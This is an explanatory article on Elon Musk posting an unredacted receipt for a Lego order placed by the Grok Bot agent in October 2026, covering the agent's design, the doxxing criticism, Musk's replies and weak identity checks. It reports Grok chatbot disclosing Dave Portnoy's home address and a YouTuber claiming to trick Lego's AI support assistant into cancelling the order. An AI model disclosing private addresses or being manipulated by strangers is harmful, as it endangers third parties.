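# Elon Musk's Grok Lego order and the personal details he posted with it, October 2026

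## What Musk posted, and the shopping agent behind it

On 11 October 2026 Elon Musk posted screenshots of a Lego Star Wars order on X, the social network he owns. Grok Bot, an AI agent from his company SpaceXAI, had placed the order, and he wanted to show how little work it had taken. He had not blacked out the personal details, which included postal addresses and part of a card number. His account had 241.7 million followers, according to *Brain Genius Elon Musk Posts Private Info To X App* (Marquis, 2026). Within hours people on X were saying that he had doxxed himself. Doxxing means publishing details that identify or locate a person, usually without their consent.

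### The posts of 10 and 11 October

On Saturday 10 October, during a weekend of promotion, Musk told his followers that they could shop with Grok Bot by sending it a photograph of their credit card, and that it would then search the web for the best price and place the order. When someone remarked that Amazon had started to block Grok, Musk replied that Grok would find another way to make the purchase. He said he had just ordered Lego, and Grok had bought it directly from Lego's official site. A Chinese report of the exchange, 凤凰网's *马斯克称给信用卡拍照就能用Grok购物* (2026), dates it to 11 October because of the time difference. The report first appeared at 13:18 in Beijing, a little past midnight in Texas.

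Musk posted the screenshots on Sunday 11 October, writing that he had asked Grok Bot to find out which Lego Star Wars sets were the "most fun" for "young kids" and buy them. "As easy as that," he added. Raw Story's *'Just canceled your order'* (2026), published that morning, reported that the screenshots showed the bot confirming an order of five Lego sets for $241.34, charged to Musk's American Express card, along with the confirmation page from Lego's shop. *מאסק ביקש מגרוק להזמין לו לגו, וחשף את פרטיו האישיים* (גינזבורג, 2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, gave the same figures. Neither Raw Story nor The Yeshiva World's *AI DEMO BACKFIRES* named the sets, so their readers cannot tell whether the agent chose well for young children.

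The Lego purchase Musk mentioned on Saturday was very probably the one in Sunday's pictures, though he never said so. Both came from Lego's own shop, and on both days he spoke of having "just" done it. If they were the same purchase, the agent bought the sets before most of the audience for the demonstration had heard of it, and the screenshots showed a finished purchase.

Some reports added details that Musk had not given. PCWPlus' *Elon Musk be akarta mutatni, milyen menő a Grok*, a Hungarian article of 13 October, said he was buying a present for his son. Musk wrote only "young kids" and did not say whose. The article also said he had photographed both sides of his card so that the agent could pay. In Saturday's post he recommended photographing a card, but in the post about the Lego order he did not explain how the agent had got his own. PCWPlus seems to have combined the two posts.

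A more common mistake is naming the wrong product. Amoussou (2026), in *Elon Musk révèle involontairement ses données personnelles*, wrote that Musk had given the job to Grok, the chatbot built into X. The Yeshiva World also called the buyer "the chatbot" at first, but later in the article correctly identified it as Grok Bot. Abraham (2026), in *Elon Musk mocked after appearing to dox himself*, quoted Musk as writing "Grok @Bot", which suggests he meant the agent. The Grok chat app and Grok Bot are separate apps with different sign-ins, and only Grok Bot has its own computer to shop with.

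### How Grok Bot works

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser, rather than only answering in text. If a parent asks for good Lego kits for a four-year-old, a chatbot returns a list and leaves the buying to the parent. An agent can also go to the shop's website, fill the basket, enter a delivery address and reach or complete the checkout. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) likewise distinguished planning and acting from generating an answer. It also described a tradeoff for users, since an agent that signs in to a system may gain access to whatever that system holds.

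SpaceXAI launched Grok Bot on 11 August 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), describes a set of "AI teammates", and nearly all its examples are office tasks. One Bot updates sales records from call notes and drafts the follow-up messages. Another processes emailed invoices, and a third reproduces a software fault and files the report. A user can create several Bots, give each a role, and let them pass work to one another.

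Unlike a chat window, Grok Bot gives every account one computer in the cloud. The computer has a browser, a file system and a terminal (a window for typed commands), according to *Introducing Grok Bot*, a launch notice from Cursor, the coding-software company that shares in the product. Files and logins stay on the machine between tasks, so a Bot that signs in to a shop on Monday may still be signed in on Thursday. Work also continues after the user closes the laptop or puts away the phone, because it doesn't depend on the user's own device.

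Grok Bot can use an outside service in two ways. If the service has a connector, a ready-made link through which one program passes structured requests to another, the Bot can use that. Otherwise it relies on "computer use", which means operating the ordinary website on its screen much as a person would. SpaceXAI emphasized this second method at the launch because it works on sites that offer no link for software. The Lego order was presumably placed this way, which would not have required the shop to prepare anything for Grok Bot or even know about it.

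In June 2026 SpaceXAI and Gopuff, an American rapid-delivery company, introduced an earlier Grok-based shopping assistant, called Go, inside Gopuff's own app. According to 凤凰网, Go uses Gopuff's stock and delivery data, suggests a basket based on the customer's location, past orders and the time of day, and lets returning customers check out with one tap. Unlike Grok Bot, which can try any shop on the web but can be refused by any of them, Go has Gopuff's full cooperation and can sell only what Gopuff stocks.

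SpaceXAI concedes that last point in its *Frequently asked questions*, last updated on 12 November 2026. A site may block automated visitors, ask for a fresh login or present a CAPTCHA, a test to tell people from programs. In those cases the Bot should hand the step to its user and not try to get round it. Some sites refuse all traffic from cloud computers. For these, the user can sign in on the Bot's machine or switch on a setting that routes the Bot's traffic through the user's own internet connection. Musk's answer about Amazon fits this well enough if "another way" meant another shop, as his Lego example suggests.

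Users give Grok Bot a task by messaging it in ordinary language from the desktop or phone app, and they can continue the conversation later on either device. By November they could also give it a post on X by tagging its account there. Musk, by his own summary, asked it in one sentence to find out which Lego kits are the most fun and then buy them. The Bot keeps some information between conversations, such as stable preferences and summaries of earlier work. It can also learn a procedure from a single demonstration by the user and save it as a routine to repeat on request or on a schedule.

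All of a user's Bots work on the same machine and share its files, browser sessions and logins, so a shop account opened for one Bot is available to the others. SpaceXAI warns, "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." Passwords are somewhat better protected. A Bot can sign in with credentials from a password manager or a secure form without seeing the values. If a site requires a passkey or another step that only a person can complete, the user briefly takes over the machine.

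Before completing a task, an agent may stop and ask its user to allow or deny an action such as a payment. At the launch SpaceXAI promised that Bots "only come back when something needs your approval", but that wording does not specify which actions need approval. According to the company's more careful November answers, whether an action stops depends on the tool, the action's risk and any review rules the user has switched on. SpaceXAI says only that sensitive or consequential actions "can" stop. It advises users to add "Ask first" rules for particular kinds of action, and its examples include purchasing, deleting files and publishing. If the user has the conversation open, a request for approval waits for an answer. If the work started without the user, for instance from a scheduled routine, the request lapses after about 30 minutes.

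Despite its name, Grok Bot may not use a Grok model for a given task. According to the November documentation, the product chooses a model for each task, either one of SpaceXAI's own or one from an outside supplier, and does not show the user which it has used. SpaceXAI's explanation of what a task costs mentions Opus 5.5, a model from its competitor Anthropic. If the product also worked this way in October, the Lego order demonstrated the agent as a whole, and the screenshots cannot establish whether Grok's own models were responsible.

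### Who could use it

Few people could use the agent at first. The August beta ran on desktop computers and iPhones, and was open only to subscribers of three expensive plans. These were SuperGrok Heavy, the top tier of the Grok chat service, and two coding plans, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. Businesses on enterprise contracts could join a waiting list. The agent could work on ordinary websites from the start, and had been on sale for two months when Musk showed off his Lego order.

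Access had widened by 12 November. Grok Bot then came with every paid individual Cursor plan and with the three upper tiers of The X Subscription, a newer package that also covers Cursor and the Grok apps. SuperGrok and X Premium+ subscribers could link their plans to an older Cursor account, and some people could try the agent before paying. It also ran on Windows, Linux and Android. The two lists of eligible plans date from before and after October, and they do not show exactly when each group gained access. Regular use required a paid plan on both lists, so most of Musk's 240 million followers would have had to buy one to repeat his order.

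### SpaceXAI, xAI and Cursor

Many reports of the Lego order named the shopping agent's maker as xAI, the company Musk founded in 2023 to build Grok. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket company, announced that it had bought xAI, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The business, which makes the Grok chat app, carried on as SpaceX's AI unit under the name SpaceXAI. Peers uses that name in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, and the company used it when it launched Grok Bot in August. SpaceXAI is therefore the right name for October 2026, and xAI is the company's former name. By 12 November the company was using a third name, "SpaceXSI", in the product's documentation.

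Cursor, which makes a widely used AI tool for writing software, had already worked with SpaceXAI on a model, Grok 4.5, while SpaceX was still in the process of buying the company. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase on or around 15 August, when Grok Bot was about four days old. It also cites the news site The Information, which reported, based on five anonymous insiders, that Musk told Cursor's staff at a meeting at about that time that his AI company had "fallen behind". He therefore had reason to want a visible success with a new product, though there is no evidence linking that meeting to the October posts.

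SpaceXAI says Grok Bot began as an internal prototype and spread through the company before it went on sale. Cursor's announcement used similar wording and also presented the launch as its own ("we're launching"). Neither announcement explains how the two companies divided the engineering, but users sign in to Grok Bot with a Cursor account, and Cursor's settings control whether their data may be used to train models. On older plans, Cursor also meters usage and bills for it. Deleting a Grok Bot account requires deleting the entire Cursor account.

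## The critics' case: what the screenshots showed and how people reacted

Most of the people who mocked Musk's unredacted receipt saw no need to argue further. How serious the slip was depends on what the receipt contained, and reporters' descriptions of it differed.

### What the pictures showed

Together, the Bot's message and Lego's confirmation page showed Musk's name as the recipient, a delivery address in Austin, Texas, and a separate Texas billing address. They also showed the email address for the receipt, the order number, and the card's brand (American Express) and last four digits. The only other details were the five sets ordered and the total.

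No outlet reported seeing a full card number, an expiry date, a security code, a password or a telephone number. The receipt showed only the last four of the American Express card's fifteen digits, which many shops print on paper receipts so that customers can tell which card they used. This receipt was unusual because it also showed a famous man's name, two addresses and the number of an order still in progress.

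The email address was less personal than some headlines suggested. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Shows Off Grok's Online Shopping Skills* (2026) reported that Musk had exposed "His Email", and Marquis's headline at Jalopnik, an American car site, also mentioned the email address. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克公开购物截图泄露地址和邮箱* (2026), however, the address was on Grok Bot's own mail domain. In a later message that Musk also posted, the Bot called it its own inbox. Anyone who copied the address therefore had a way to write to the agent, not to Musk's private mail.

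凤凰网 also reported a detail that the other reports left out. In the first screenshot, the Bot told Musk that it would watch for shipping emails and forward the tracking details, and added that "小X", a Chinese nickname for one of Musk's sons, would have a great time. If the translation is faithful, the screenshots also revealed which child the toys were for, and PCWPlus had some basis for calling them a present for his son. But the Chinese writer may equally have substituted the nickname for a vaguer remark about children.

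### Where the reports differ

Reporters working from the same pictures listed different details. The table shows the details each of eight reports included in its own text, excluding any that appeared only in a quoted post. The Israeli news site כיכר השבת published one of the eight, *טעות גורלית* (2026), on the evening of 11 October.

| Report | Addresses | Email address | Order number | Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
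| גינזבורג (ynet) | delivery and billing | yes | yes | brand, last four digits |
| Raw Story | delivery | no | yes | brand |
| 凤凰网 | delivery | yes | yes | brand |
| The Yeshiva World | delivery and billing | yes | yes | brand, last four digits |
| כיכר השבת | two in Texas | no | yes | partial details |
| IBTimes UK | "Texas addresses" | yes | yes | partial details |
| PCWPlus | delivery and billing | no | yes | last four digits |
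| Amoussou | delivery and billing | yes | yes | brand, last four digits |

The shorter lists look like omissions, since nobody denied that the other details were there. The accounts contradict each other only on redaction. PCWPlus described the addresses as blurred but still perfectly legible, whereas Amoussou wrote that Musk had not masked the screenshot at all, and 凤凰网 reported that everything was visible. PCWPlus's Hungarian writer may have seen a copy that somebody else had blurred.

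A more important difference is over the words "home address", which seem to have come from posts on X. International Cyber Digest, a computer security account, used them as a taunt. Aaron Fritschner, a congressional aide who also accused Musk of hypocrisy, wrote that the screenshot "apparently" included Musk's home address. IBTimes UK then put "Home Address" in its headline on the morning of 12 October, although its photo caption mentioned only "Texas addresses". Musk had already replied that he did not live there and that his security team used the place to receive mail. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Trolled and Mocked Online After He 'Doxxes Himself'* (2026), published nearly eight hours after the first article and under another reporter's name, included that reply in its subheading.

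Other outlets were more careful. Raw Story had "his full address" in the headline, but its first sentence described the place as the address where Musk "gets his mail". כיכר השבת called it "his address" in large type and reported the denial further down. None of these reporters described checking the address, for instance against property records, so the denial rests on Musk's word. The denial also covered only one address, while the pictures showed two, and nobody explained who the billing address belonged to. The evidence supports only the description "a delivery address linked to Musk".

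### Whether "doxxing" is the right word

The term "doxxing" comes from 1990s hacker slang, in which "dropping dox" (documents) on someone meant revealing the person behind an online name. It now covers publishing identifying details of any sort, but it usually implies that the victim did not consent, and often that whoever published the details wants others to harass the victim. Musk did publish such details, but he chose to post the picture himself and plainly meant no harm to its subject.

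Futurism reported an earlier case involving Grok that was closer to the usual meaning of doxxing. Dave Portnoy, founder of the American sports site Barstool Sports, had posted a photograph of his vandalized home on X. It showed his mailbox and some of the garden, but no address. When a user who liked the mailbox asked Grok where the house was, the chatbot replied with a street address in Florida.

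"Doxxing yourself" is a looser, joking use of the word for people who accidentally reveal too much about themselves. Journalists had applied it to Musk before. In June 2025 he published the results of a drug test to rebut reports about his drug use, and The Daily Beast pointed out that the page also showed the last four digits of his Social Security number. Raw Story's headline began *Elon Musk drops drug test to prove he's clean* and ended "accidentally doxes himself". By October 2026 the phrase was familiar enough that critics used it without explanation.

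On the strict definition, the critics were using the wrong word, at least in Musk's own case. But if his security staff collect mail at the delivery address, as he said in his defence, the picture showed the public where to find people who had not agreed to that. גינזבורג made a similar point on ynet, that a suspicious parcel would endanger whoever was handling deliveries there.

### The mockery on X and the argument behind it

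Reporters most often quoted International Cyber Digest's post, which read, "OPSEC level: broadcasting my home address and order details to 242 million followers." OPSEC is short for operational security, a military term for keeping small facts away from an adversary who could piece them together. People in computer security also use it more loosely to mean personal caution online. An order number or a card brand means little by itself. The joke was that Musk had already gathered such details for an adversary by posting them in one image with his name attached.

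Matt Lowne, a YouTuber, wrote, "Did he just dox himself lmao." After Musk's denial, a user replied, "Doxxed himself then issued a correction, elite opsec tbh." Enderman, another YouTuber, told Musk he had just cancelled the order for him, which Musk disputed.

Matt Royer, a Democratic strategist, came closer to making an argument by connecting two of Musk's posts. He first ridiculed Musk's advice to photograph a credit card and put the picture in the chat, writing, "I bet this sounds like a good plan if you're really stupid," as Raw Story reported. X users had also added a Community Note, which appears under a post to give context, pointing out that xAI itself tells users to keep personal information out of their prompts. After Musk posted the Lego screenshots, Royer wrote, "And then to prove it, Elon just....doxxed himself???" His point was that Musk had asked the public to trust his judgment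 about payment details and had shown, within a day or so, how careless he was with his own.

Royer and Fritschner both work in Democratic politics and had their own reasons to enjoy the moment, but people with no such stake made the same complaint. PCWPlus, a computer site, gave perhaps the fullest version. It argued that someone who develops AI cannot take online safety lightly in his daily life, least of all while promoting his own product, and that Musk's reaction afterwards was worse than the blunder. גינזבורג considered the risk needless, especially for a man as famous and controversial as Musk, but noted that there was no sign of a concrete threat.

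This criticism of Musk is hard to answer. He has often cited his own safety, and he employs a security team that has its mail sent to a separate address. Covering six or seven lines of a screenshot takes a minute. He had also made this mistake before. In August 2022 he posted a letter from a Stanford professor without hiding the address on it, and joked that he "might need a new PO Box". Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Accidentally Revealed His Personal Address on Twitter* described the letter as addressed to him at SpaceX's headquarters, so the headline's "personal address" was an office. The drug test followed in 2025, and the Lego receipt was the third such slip in a little over four years. Twice, a headline made the address sound more private than anyone had shown it to be.

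The critics' case is much weaker as a criticism of the shopping agent. כיכר השבת presented the episode as an example of the risks of AI tools with access to payment details. In the only comment under the article, a reader objected that the trouble came from showing things to millions of people, and that it would have been the same if Musk had ordered the Lego himself and shared the receipt. The reader was right, because the bot put the details in a message to its user, where an order confirmation belongs, and Musk then posted them on a public page. The Yeshiva World likewise said that the details became public through Musk's screenshot and not through any reported breach of Grok.

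An incident from the year before was better evidence of how Grok handles private data. Fortune (2025) reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with the Grok chat app. The app's "share" button created a web address for a conversation, which a user might send to a friend or to their own email. The app also put the address on Grok's website, where search engines could find it, apparently without the user's knowledge. The exposed conversations included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. The product's design caused that exposure, but the product was not Grok Bot, and the people quoted in October did not mention the incident.

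### The press coverage

凤凰网 places Musk's post at around midnight on Saturday night, and the first reports appeared within hours. ynet had published an article by 8:50 on Sunday morning, New York time, and Raw Story followed about an hour later. 凤凰网 published its report in the late evening, Beijing time. The Yeshiva World, which serves Orthodox Jewish readers in New York, and כיכר השבת published theirs at almost the same time that afternoon.

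On Monday 12 October IBTimes UK ran the two articles on the screenshots and a third, *Elon Musk Gives Financial Advice* (2026), on the suggestion that people photograph their credit cards. The third article's summary called the Lego purchase a "test order", which understates it, since the order went through and the Bot reported a charge to a real card. PCWPlus followed on Tuesday and Amoussou, in Benin, on Wednesday. Jalopnik came last, on Thursday 15 October, with a headline calling Musk a "Brain Genius" and a summary line advising readers not to let "the AI" shop for them.

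Very little of this was original reporting. Journalists could see the screenshots and Musk's words for themselves, and the list of exposed details is reliable because several people read the same picture and made compatible lists. Nearly everything else came from X. Raw Story built its account from about nine posts, including Musk's own, and a reference to an earlier story in The Daily Beast. None of the articles by Raw Story, The Yeshiva World, כיכר השבת, PCWPlus or Amoussou includes a statement from Lego, American Express or SpaceXAI.

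Some outlets also drew on one another's reporting. The Yeshiva World attributed its summary of xAI's privacy policy to "the report" without naming one. Its article and ynet's include the same International Cyber Digest post, the same version of Musk's denial, the same points about data retention and the same caveat that the screenshot cannot show whether Musk approved the payment himself. ynet had published more than five hours earlier, so the unnamed report was very probably ynet's, and the agreement between the two articles should not be counted as independent confirmation.

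No international news agency or leading world newspaper appears to have covered the story. IBTimes UK credits its picture of Musk to AFP, the French news agency, but that doesn't show that AFP reported on the order. Two of the outlets that did run the story, ynet and 凤凰网, have large national readerships. But it spread as light entertainment, through sites that can turn a few posts into an article in an hour, and no outlet with time to check the story with Lego seems to have covered it.

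### How many people saw it, and whether it stayed up

Several reports gave Musk's follower count rather than the number of people who saw the post. International Cyber Digest put the count at 242 million, while ynet, The Yeshiva World, כיכר השבת and Amoussou all wrote "more than 240 million". Both figures are consistent with Marquis's more exact count. Entrepreneur reported that he had 104 million followers at the time of the Stanford letter.

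A follower count doesn't measure how many people saw a post. Many accounts are dormant or automated, and active users see only a fraction of what the people they follow post. People can also find a post through a repost, a search or a news article without following its author. X displays a view count on posts, but none of the reporters recorded it. כיכר השבת still said in its headline that Musk had revealed his address before hundreds of millions of people. The only other figure comes from Grok Bot, which told Musk, in a message he posted later, that he had exposed the order number and its inbox to "millions". That is more plausible than hundreds of millions, but the Bot gave no basis for it.

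Musk apparently left the post up unchanged. PCWPlus found it still online on 13 October, two days after it went up, and guessed that he saw no point in removing details that had leaked before. No outlet reported a deletion or an edit then or in the next two days of coverage. In the earlier cases, the Stanford letter was still up on the Monday after he posted it, and Raw Story cited a report that he had not taken down the drug test either. By 13 October, deleting the post would have achieved little, because three of the outlets that covered the slip had reprinted the screenshot or copied private details from it.

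## Musk's answer: an address already known, and an order that worked

Musk replied within hours, but only about the address and the order. Under his own post he wrote, "That address has already been doxxed multiple times." He said he didn't live there and added, "That's where my security team receives mail." Raw Story had reported both remarks by Sunday morning. In a shorter reply to International Cyber Digest, which גינזבורג quoted in Hebrew, Musk said that he received mail at the address but didn't live there. He repeated the denial to Enderman, the YouTuber who said he had cancelled the order, and told him that the order still stood, adding a clown emoji.

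He then had Grok Bot check the order, and posted its answer. The Bot reported that it had opened Lego's order page and found all five sets, at the same total, with the status "In Warehouse". It said Lego no longer lets anyone cancel or change an order at that stage, and that it would keep checking daily and send the tracking details when the parcel left. In the rest of the message, which 凤凰网 translated at length, the Bot said that pranksters were flooding its inbox, that somebody had used its email address to open a Lego account, and that it was ignoring them all. Musk posted a laughing-crying emoji.

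Musk never argued his position at length, but his replies add up to a respectable case. Anyone determined to find the address could have found it before Sunday, and they would not find Musk there. As an adult, he was free to publish his own details. The agent bought the toys he had asked for, and an attempt to cancel the order failed.

The last point has the best evidence, though it relies on the Bot's reading of Lego's page, and the sets had not yet left the warehouse. But it does the least to answer the critics, whom IBTimes UK described as questioning "the decision to publish unredacted purchase information". That decision could be a mistake even if the order went through.

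### Whether earlier publication removes the harm

The claim that the address was already public is hard to check, because Musk didn't say who had published it before, or when, and no reporter named an earlier instance. It is still believable, since many people want to know where he can be found. His statement that he lives elsewhere is also believable. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Accidentally Doxxes Himself While Sharing Results of a Drug Test* reports that he had up to 20 bodyguards with the powers of federal marshals during his time in the White House, and a man with that much protection might well have his parcels sent somewhere other than his house.

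Futurism considered much the same defence of Grok after the chatbot gave out people's home addresses. One could argue that Grok was only sifting through databases already on the web that collect addresses, emails and other records. Those databases generally don't break US federal privacy law, but they are very unpopular, and many people don't know their details are in them.

The argument is weaker for Musk's post than for a database. People who look up an address in a database already want it. Musk's post showed the address to people who had never thought of looking for it, some of whom would do something silly with it only because they had seen it. As a small piece of evidence for this, strangers began writing to the Bot's inbox soon after the post, and the Bot blamed the post. Sending a parcel takes more trouble than sending an email, so the postal address probably attracted fewer pranks,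 but nobody has reported whether it did.

Musk's post also gave readers more reason to trust the address. Addresses that circulate online are often out of date or belong to somebody else. When Grok gave out what it said was Dave Portnoy's address, Futurism could not rule out that the house was a stranger's. Musk's receipt left no such doubt, because it showed his name above an address he was using that weekend. In his replies, he confirmed the connection and also revealed that his security team takes in mail there.

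Musk may have been sensible to say this, since anyone hoping to confront him would learn that the trip was pointless. It is less welcome for his staff. "Receives mail" need not mean that guards sit there all day, and the place could be an office they visit to collect the post. But somebody still has to handle whatever arrives, including the unwanted letters and packages that גינזבורג expected. Security staff are better prepared than most people for a strange parcel, but after Sunday they had more reason to expect one.

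### What the replies left out

Musk's denial and his reassurances that the address was already public and that he lives elsewhere apply only to the delivery address, but Aaron Fritschner had separately mentioned the billing address in his criticism.

The order number could not have been "doxxed multiple times", because it was a day or so old at most. Musk answered that the order had survived, which addresses the result of the exposure but not the exposure itself. He did not mention the card, and he addressed the email address only by posting the Bot's complaint about its inbox. His claim that little was new therefore holds at best for one address, and the receipt showed several other things that the public had no obvious way of knowing.

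His right to publish his own details is a stronger argument, though Musk didn't make it. He never said whether he had left them visible on purpose or by mistake. Within hours he had read the complaints and answered some of them, and he still left the post up. Whatever he intended on Saturday night, by Sunday he was choosing to leave the details visible.

### Fritschner and the ElonJet suspensions

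Fritschner is chief of staff to Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. He reminded his followers that Musk had banned journalists for discussing an account that tracked "publicly available flight information", and had called that doxxing. He added that Musk had now posted a screenshot that apparently included his own home and billing addresses.

Jack Sweeney, later a student at the University of Central Florida, set up the account, @ElonJet, in June 2020 to report the movements of Musk's private jet from public data. Musk once offered him $5,000, and Sweeney asked for $50,000 or an internship. In October 2022 Musk bought Twitter, now called X, where the account ran.

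Twitter suspended @ElonJet on Wednesday 14 December 2022, after Musk said that the site did not allow people to share someone's current location, Semafor reported. Twitter had changed its policy to forbid this. At about the same time, it suspended more than 25 other accounts that tracked the aircraft of billionaires, government agencies and others, according to a New York Times report quoted by IFJ, the international federation of journalists' unions. Musk said that a "crazy stalker" in Los Angeles had used @ElonJet to follow a car carrying one of his children, and that such accounts amounted to doxxing, according to MPR News' *Twitter suspends several journalists who shared information about Musk's jet* (2022).

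*Twitter bans the accounts of rival Mastodon and tech journalists* (Gordon, 2022) reported that on Thursday night Twitter suspended more than half a dozen technology journalists and the account of Mastodon, a competing social network. Mastodon had pointed out that @ElonJet was still active on its own service. Some of the journalists had written about the jet account, and according to IFJ none of them received an explanation. Musk said publicly that they had posted "my exact real-time location, basically assassination coordinates". Fortune (2022) noted that he gave no evidence. He then polled Twitter users on when to end the suspensions, and 58.7 per cent voted to end them at once and 41.3 per cent to wait seven days. Most of the accounts were back on Saturday 17 December. IFJ reported that Linette Lopez, of Business Insider, was the only journalist still suspended.

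Fritschner's summary is fair, but it leaves out what Musk cared about most in 2022, which was people sharing his live location. Snopes quotes him as saying that criticizing him all day was fine, but "doxxing my real-time location and endangering my family is not." Someone pursuing Musk could learn from a jet tracker where to wait for him that evening, which an address where he doesn't live wouldn't reveal.

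### What X's rule allows

Musk broke no rule of his own site by posting the receipt, and Fritschner didn't say that he had. X's *Private Content* (2024) forbids users to post another person's home address, non-public email address or card details without that person's permission, but expressly permits "people sharing their own private information". That distinction is sound, because someone can show private details to some people and still object when another person spreads them more widely. If the charge is only that Musk did to himself what he had punished others for doing to him, the answer is that he consented.

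Musk can consent only for himself, not for his security staff. If 凤凰网 translated the first screenshot correctly, the screenshot also indicated which of his sons the Lego was for. That is much less serious than a stranger following a child's car, but it is somewhat at odds with the reason he gave in 2022.

Musk's opening argument in October 2026, that the address was already out, raises a second difficulty. The flight data behind @ElonJet was public too, and Twitter held in 2022 that this made no difference. X's *Politika v oblasti súkromných informácií a médií*, a Slovak help page, preserves an older wording of the rule, which bans live location "regardless if this information is publicly available". The 2024 text has no separate clause on live location, though its ban on sharing "physical location information" may still cover some cases. If earlier publication is a good excuse for repeating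 an address, Sweeney and the journalists could have used it for the flight data. Musk can avoid the contradiction by relying on his other point, that nobody can use this address to find him, which would have been a better argument to start with.

X's current rule treats the two halves in much the same way. Its moderators may decide that information is not private if its owner has already published it elsewhere. They may still act against posts of a publicly known home address because of the risk of physical harm, but business premises get no such protection once their location is publicly available. X would probably allow even a stranger to post an address that is nobody's home and that many people already know. If a stranger had posted the whole receipt, Musk could at least have complained about the email address and arguably about the card details. He gave up most of that complaint by publishing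 them himself, because the rule also lets users repeat information that is publicly available elsewhere, as long as they don't do it abusively.

The Portnoy case is different because Grok gave out another person's home address, with no sign that he had agreed to it. Under the rule as written, an ordinary user who did the same could lose the post and, for a repeat offence, the account.

### The drug test of June 2025

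Raw Story and The Daily Beast had both mentioned Musk's carelessness alongside the jet suspensions sixteen months before Fritschner did, though The Daily Beast wrongly placed the suspensions in March. They were writing about two laboratory reports that Musk posted on X to rebut the New York Times, which had reported that he took so much ketamine it had affected his bladder.

On a Tuesday, Musk posted a urine test that found none of 16 substances. The next day he posted a hair test and challenged reporters to publish their own. The hair test report included the last four digits of his Social Security number, which American institutions use to identify people. Musk Watch, a newsletter that follows his companies, also traced the leak to that report. The Daily Beast asked him for comment, but by that Friday he had said nothing about the digits.

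This closely resembles the Lego order. Both times, Musk posted a whole document to prove something. He didn't need to include four digits of a government number to show that he was clean, or a street address to show that a Bot could buy Lego. X's rule allowed him to publish both, since the information was his.

The earlier slip was probably more serious. An order number is much less useful once the parcel arrives, but people usually keep a Social Security number for life. Raw Story, citing the Daily Mail, reported that the last four digits are more useful to a fraudster when combined with a name, birthdate and address. Musk's name and birthdate are public. The amount already known about him is therefore a poor reason for him to relax about the rest, because each new detail is easier to combine with the others.

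## What a stranger could do with the details

Within hours of Musk posting his receipt, the YouTuber Enderman said he had used it to cancel the order. He wrote, "Just canceled your order, don't share your info online guys," and posted screenshots of a chat with Lego's AI customer service assistant.

### The cancellation Enderman claimed

The screenshots are stronger evidence that Enderman tried to cancel the order than that the order was cancelled. Raw Story wrote that Enderman appeared to use the order number to ask for a cancellation, but did not report that Lego had granted it. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Tries to Convince Followers to Let Grok Control Their Credit*, wrote that Enderman "supposedly tricked" the assistant. Chat screenshots are easy to fake, and even genuine ones show only what the assistant wrote. A support chatbot may say an order is cancelled when it has only passed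 on the request, or when it is wrong.

According to Landymore, another joker soon claimed that he had used the same assistant to reinstate Musk's order, place 400 more orders for the same product and redirect the delivery to Little St James, the island that Jeffrey Epstein owned. He almost certainly invented this, since Grok Bot later found the original five sets at the original total. That doesn't prove that Enderman invented his chat too, but it does show that a screenshot of this kind is weak evidence by itself.

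The "In Warehouse" status that the Bot reported is also evidence against Enderman's claim. Lego's guide to order statuses has a separate "Canceled" label and states that Lego makes no changes once an order is in the warehouse, so the cancellation probably never took effect. This is unconfirmed, because the only evidence of the status is a message from Musk's own agent, which Musk chose to publish, and no outlet quoted Lego on the matter.

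### What Lego asks for

A stranger who wanted to interfere with Musk's Lego order had very little time, perhaps a day. Lego gives customers what it calls a "very small window" to cancel online, which closes when any item in the order reaches the "In Warehouse" stage, according to its help page on cancelling. After that, customers can still ask Lego to cancel individual items that haven't reached that stage, but Lego will no longer change the delivery address. They can also return the order when it arrives.

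Lego's checks on who is asking are less clear. Customers with an account sign in to see their orders, while guests give the order number and email address, according to Lego's *How to view your order history*. Musk's screenshots showed both, which is all Lego asks for if the Bot checked out as a guest. No reporter established whether it did, but it probably had no account, because it complained that somebody had opened one with its email address, and shops usually allow only one account per address.

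Changing an order may take more proof than looking it up, but Lego doesn't publish what its assistant or staff require before they cancel or redirect one. According to Lego's American contact page, its chatbot, Sophia, can "help with lots of topics" or transfer the customer to a person, but the company doesn't say there whether Sophia can cancel an order unaided. Lego tells buyers who are unsure whether a purchase went through that staff can check for an order even if the customer never received a number. Staff must therefore have another way of matching people to orders, and it may well be stricter.

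Some shops ask guests for a third fact. Samsung's *How do I check the status of order placed as a guest?* lists the order number, the email address and either a postcode or a phone number. *How do I cancel or change my order?*, from the online clothing shop Threadless, lists the order number, the email address and the billing postcode. These checks are harder to pass by guessing, but they give little protection against someone who has seen the whole receipt, because receipts often show all three facts, as Musk's did.

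### Why companies accept such facts

A company can't see who is on the other end of a phone call or chat, so it asks for things the real customer ought to know, such as an order number, an email address, a billing address or the last four digits of a card. This is quick, needs no equipment and works for people who have forgotten their password, who are the ones most likely to call.

Using personal facts to verify identity is weak because other people can know the same facts. Companies also disagree about which facts are secret, so one may treat the last four digits of a card as harmless while another accepts them as proof of identity. Nobody can buy anything with those digits alone, but an impostor can combine them with a name and address to deceive a company that accepts the combination.

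### Mat Honan's accounts in 2012

On 3 August 2012, hackers exploited this disagreement to take over the Apple, Google and Twitter accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist at the technology magazine Wired. They did it mostly by talking to customer service. *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (Honan, 2012) gives a full account, written after one of the hackers explained the method to him.

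Amazon's telephone support trusted a caller who knew Honan's name, email address and billing address, which eventually let the hackers see the last four digits of his card. Amazon displayed those digits because it considered them unimportant, but Apple considered them private, and its telephone support accepted them with the billing address as proof that the caller was Honan. Apple then issued a temporary password even though the caller could not answer Honan's security questions.

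The hacker called Apple at 4:33 in the afternoon, and by 5:05 the hackers had started erasing Honan's phone, tablet and laptop. They also deleted his Google account, which held eight years of messages, and posted racist and homophobic remarks from his Twitter account. Honan had no backup of his photographs from his daughter's first year. The hackers had wanted only his Twitter name, because it had just three characters, and they wiped the laptop to stop him from getting back in.

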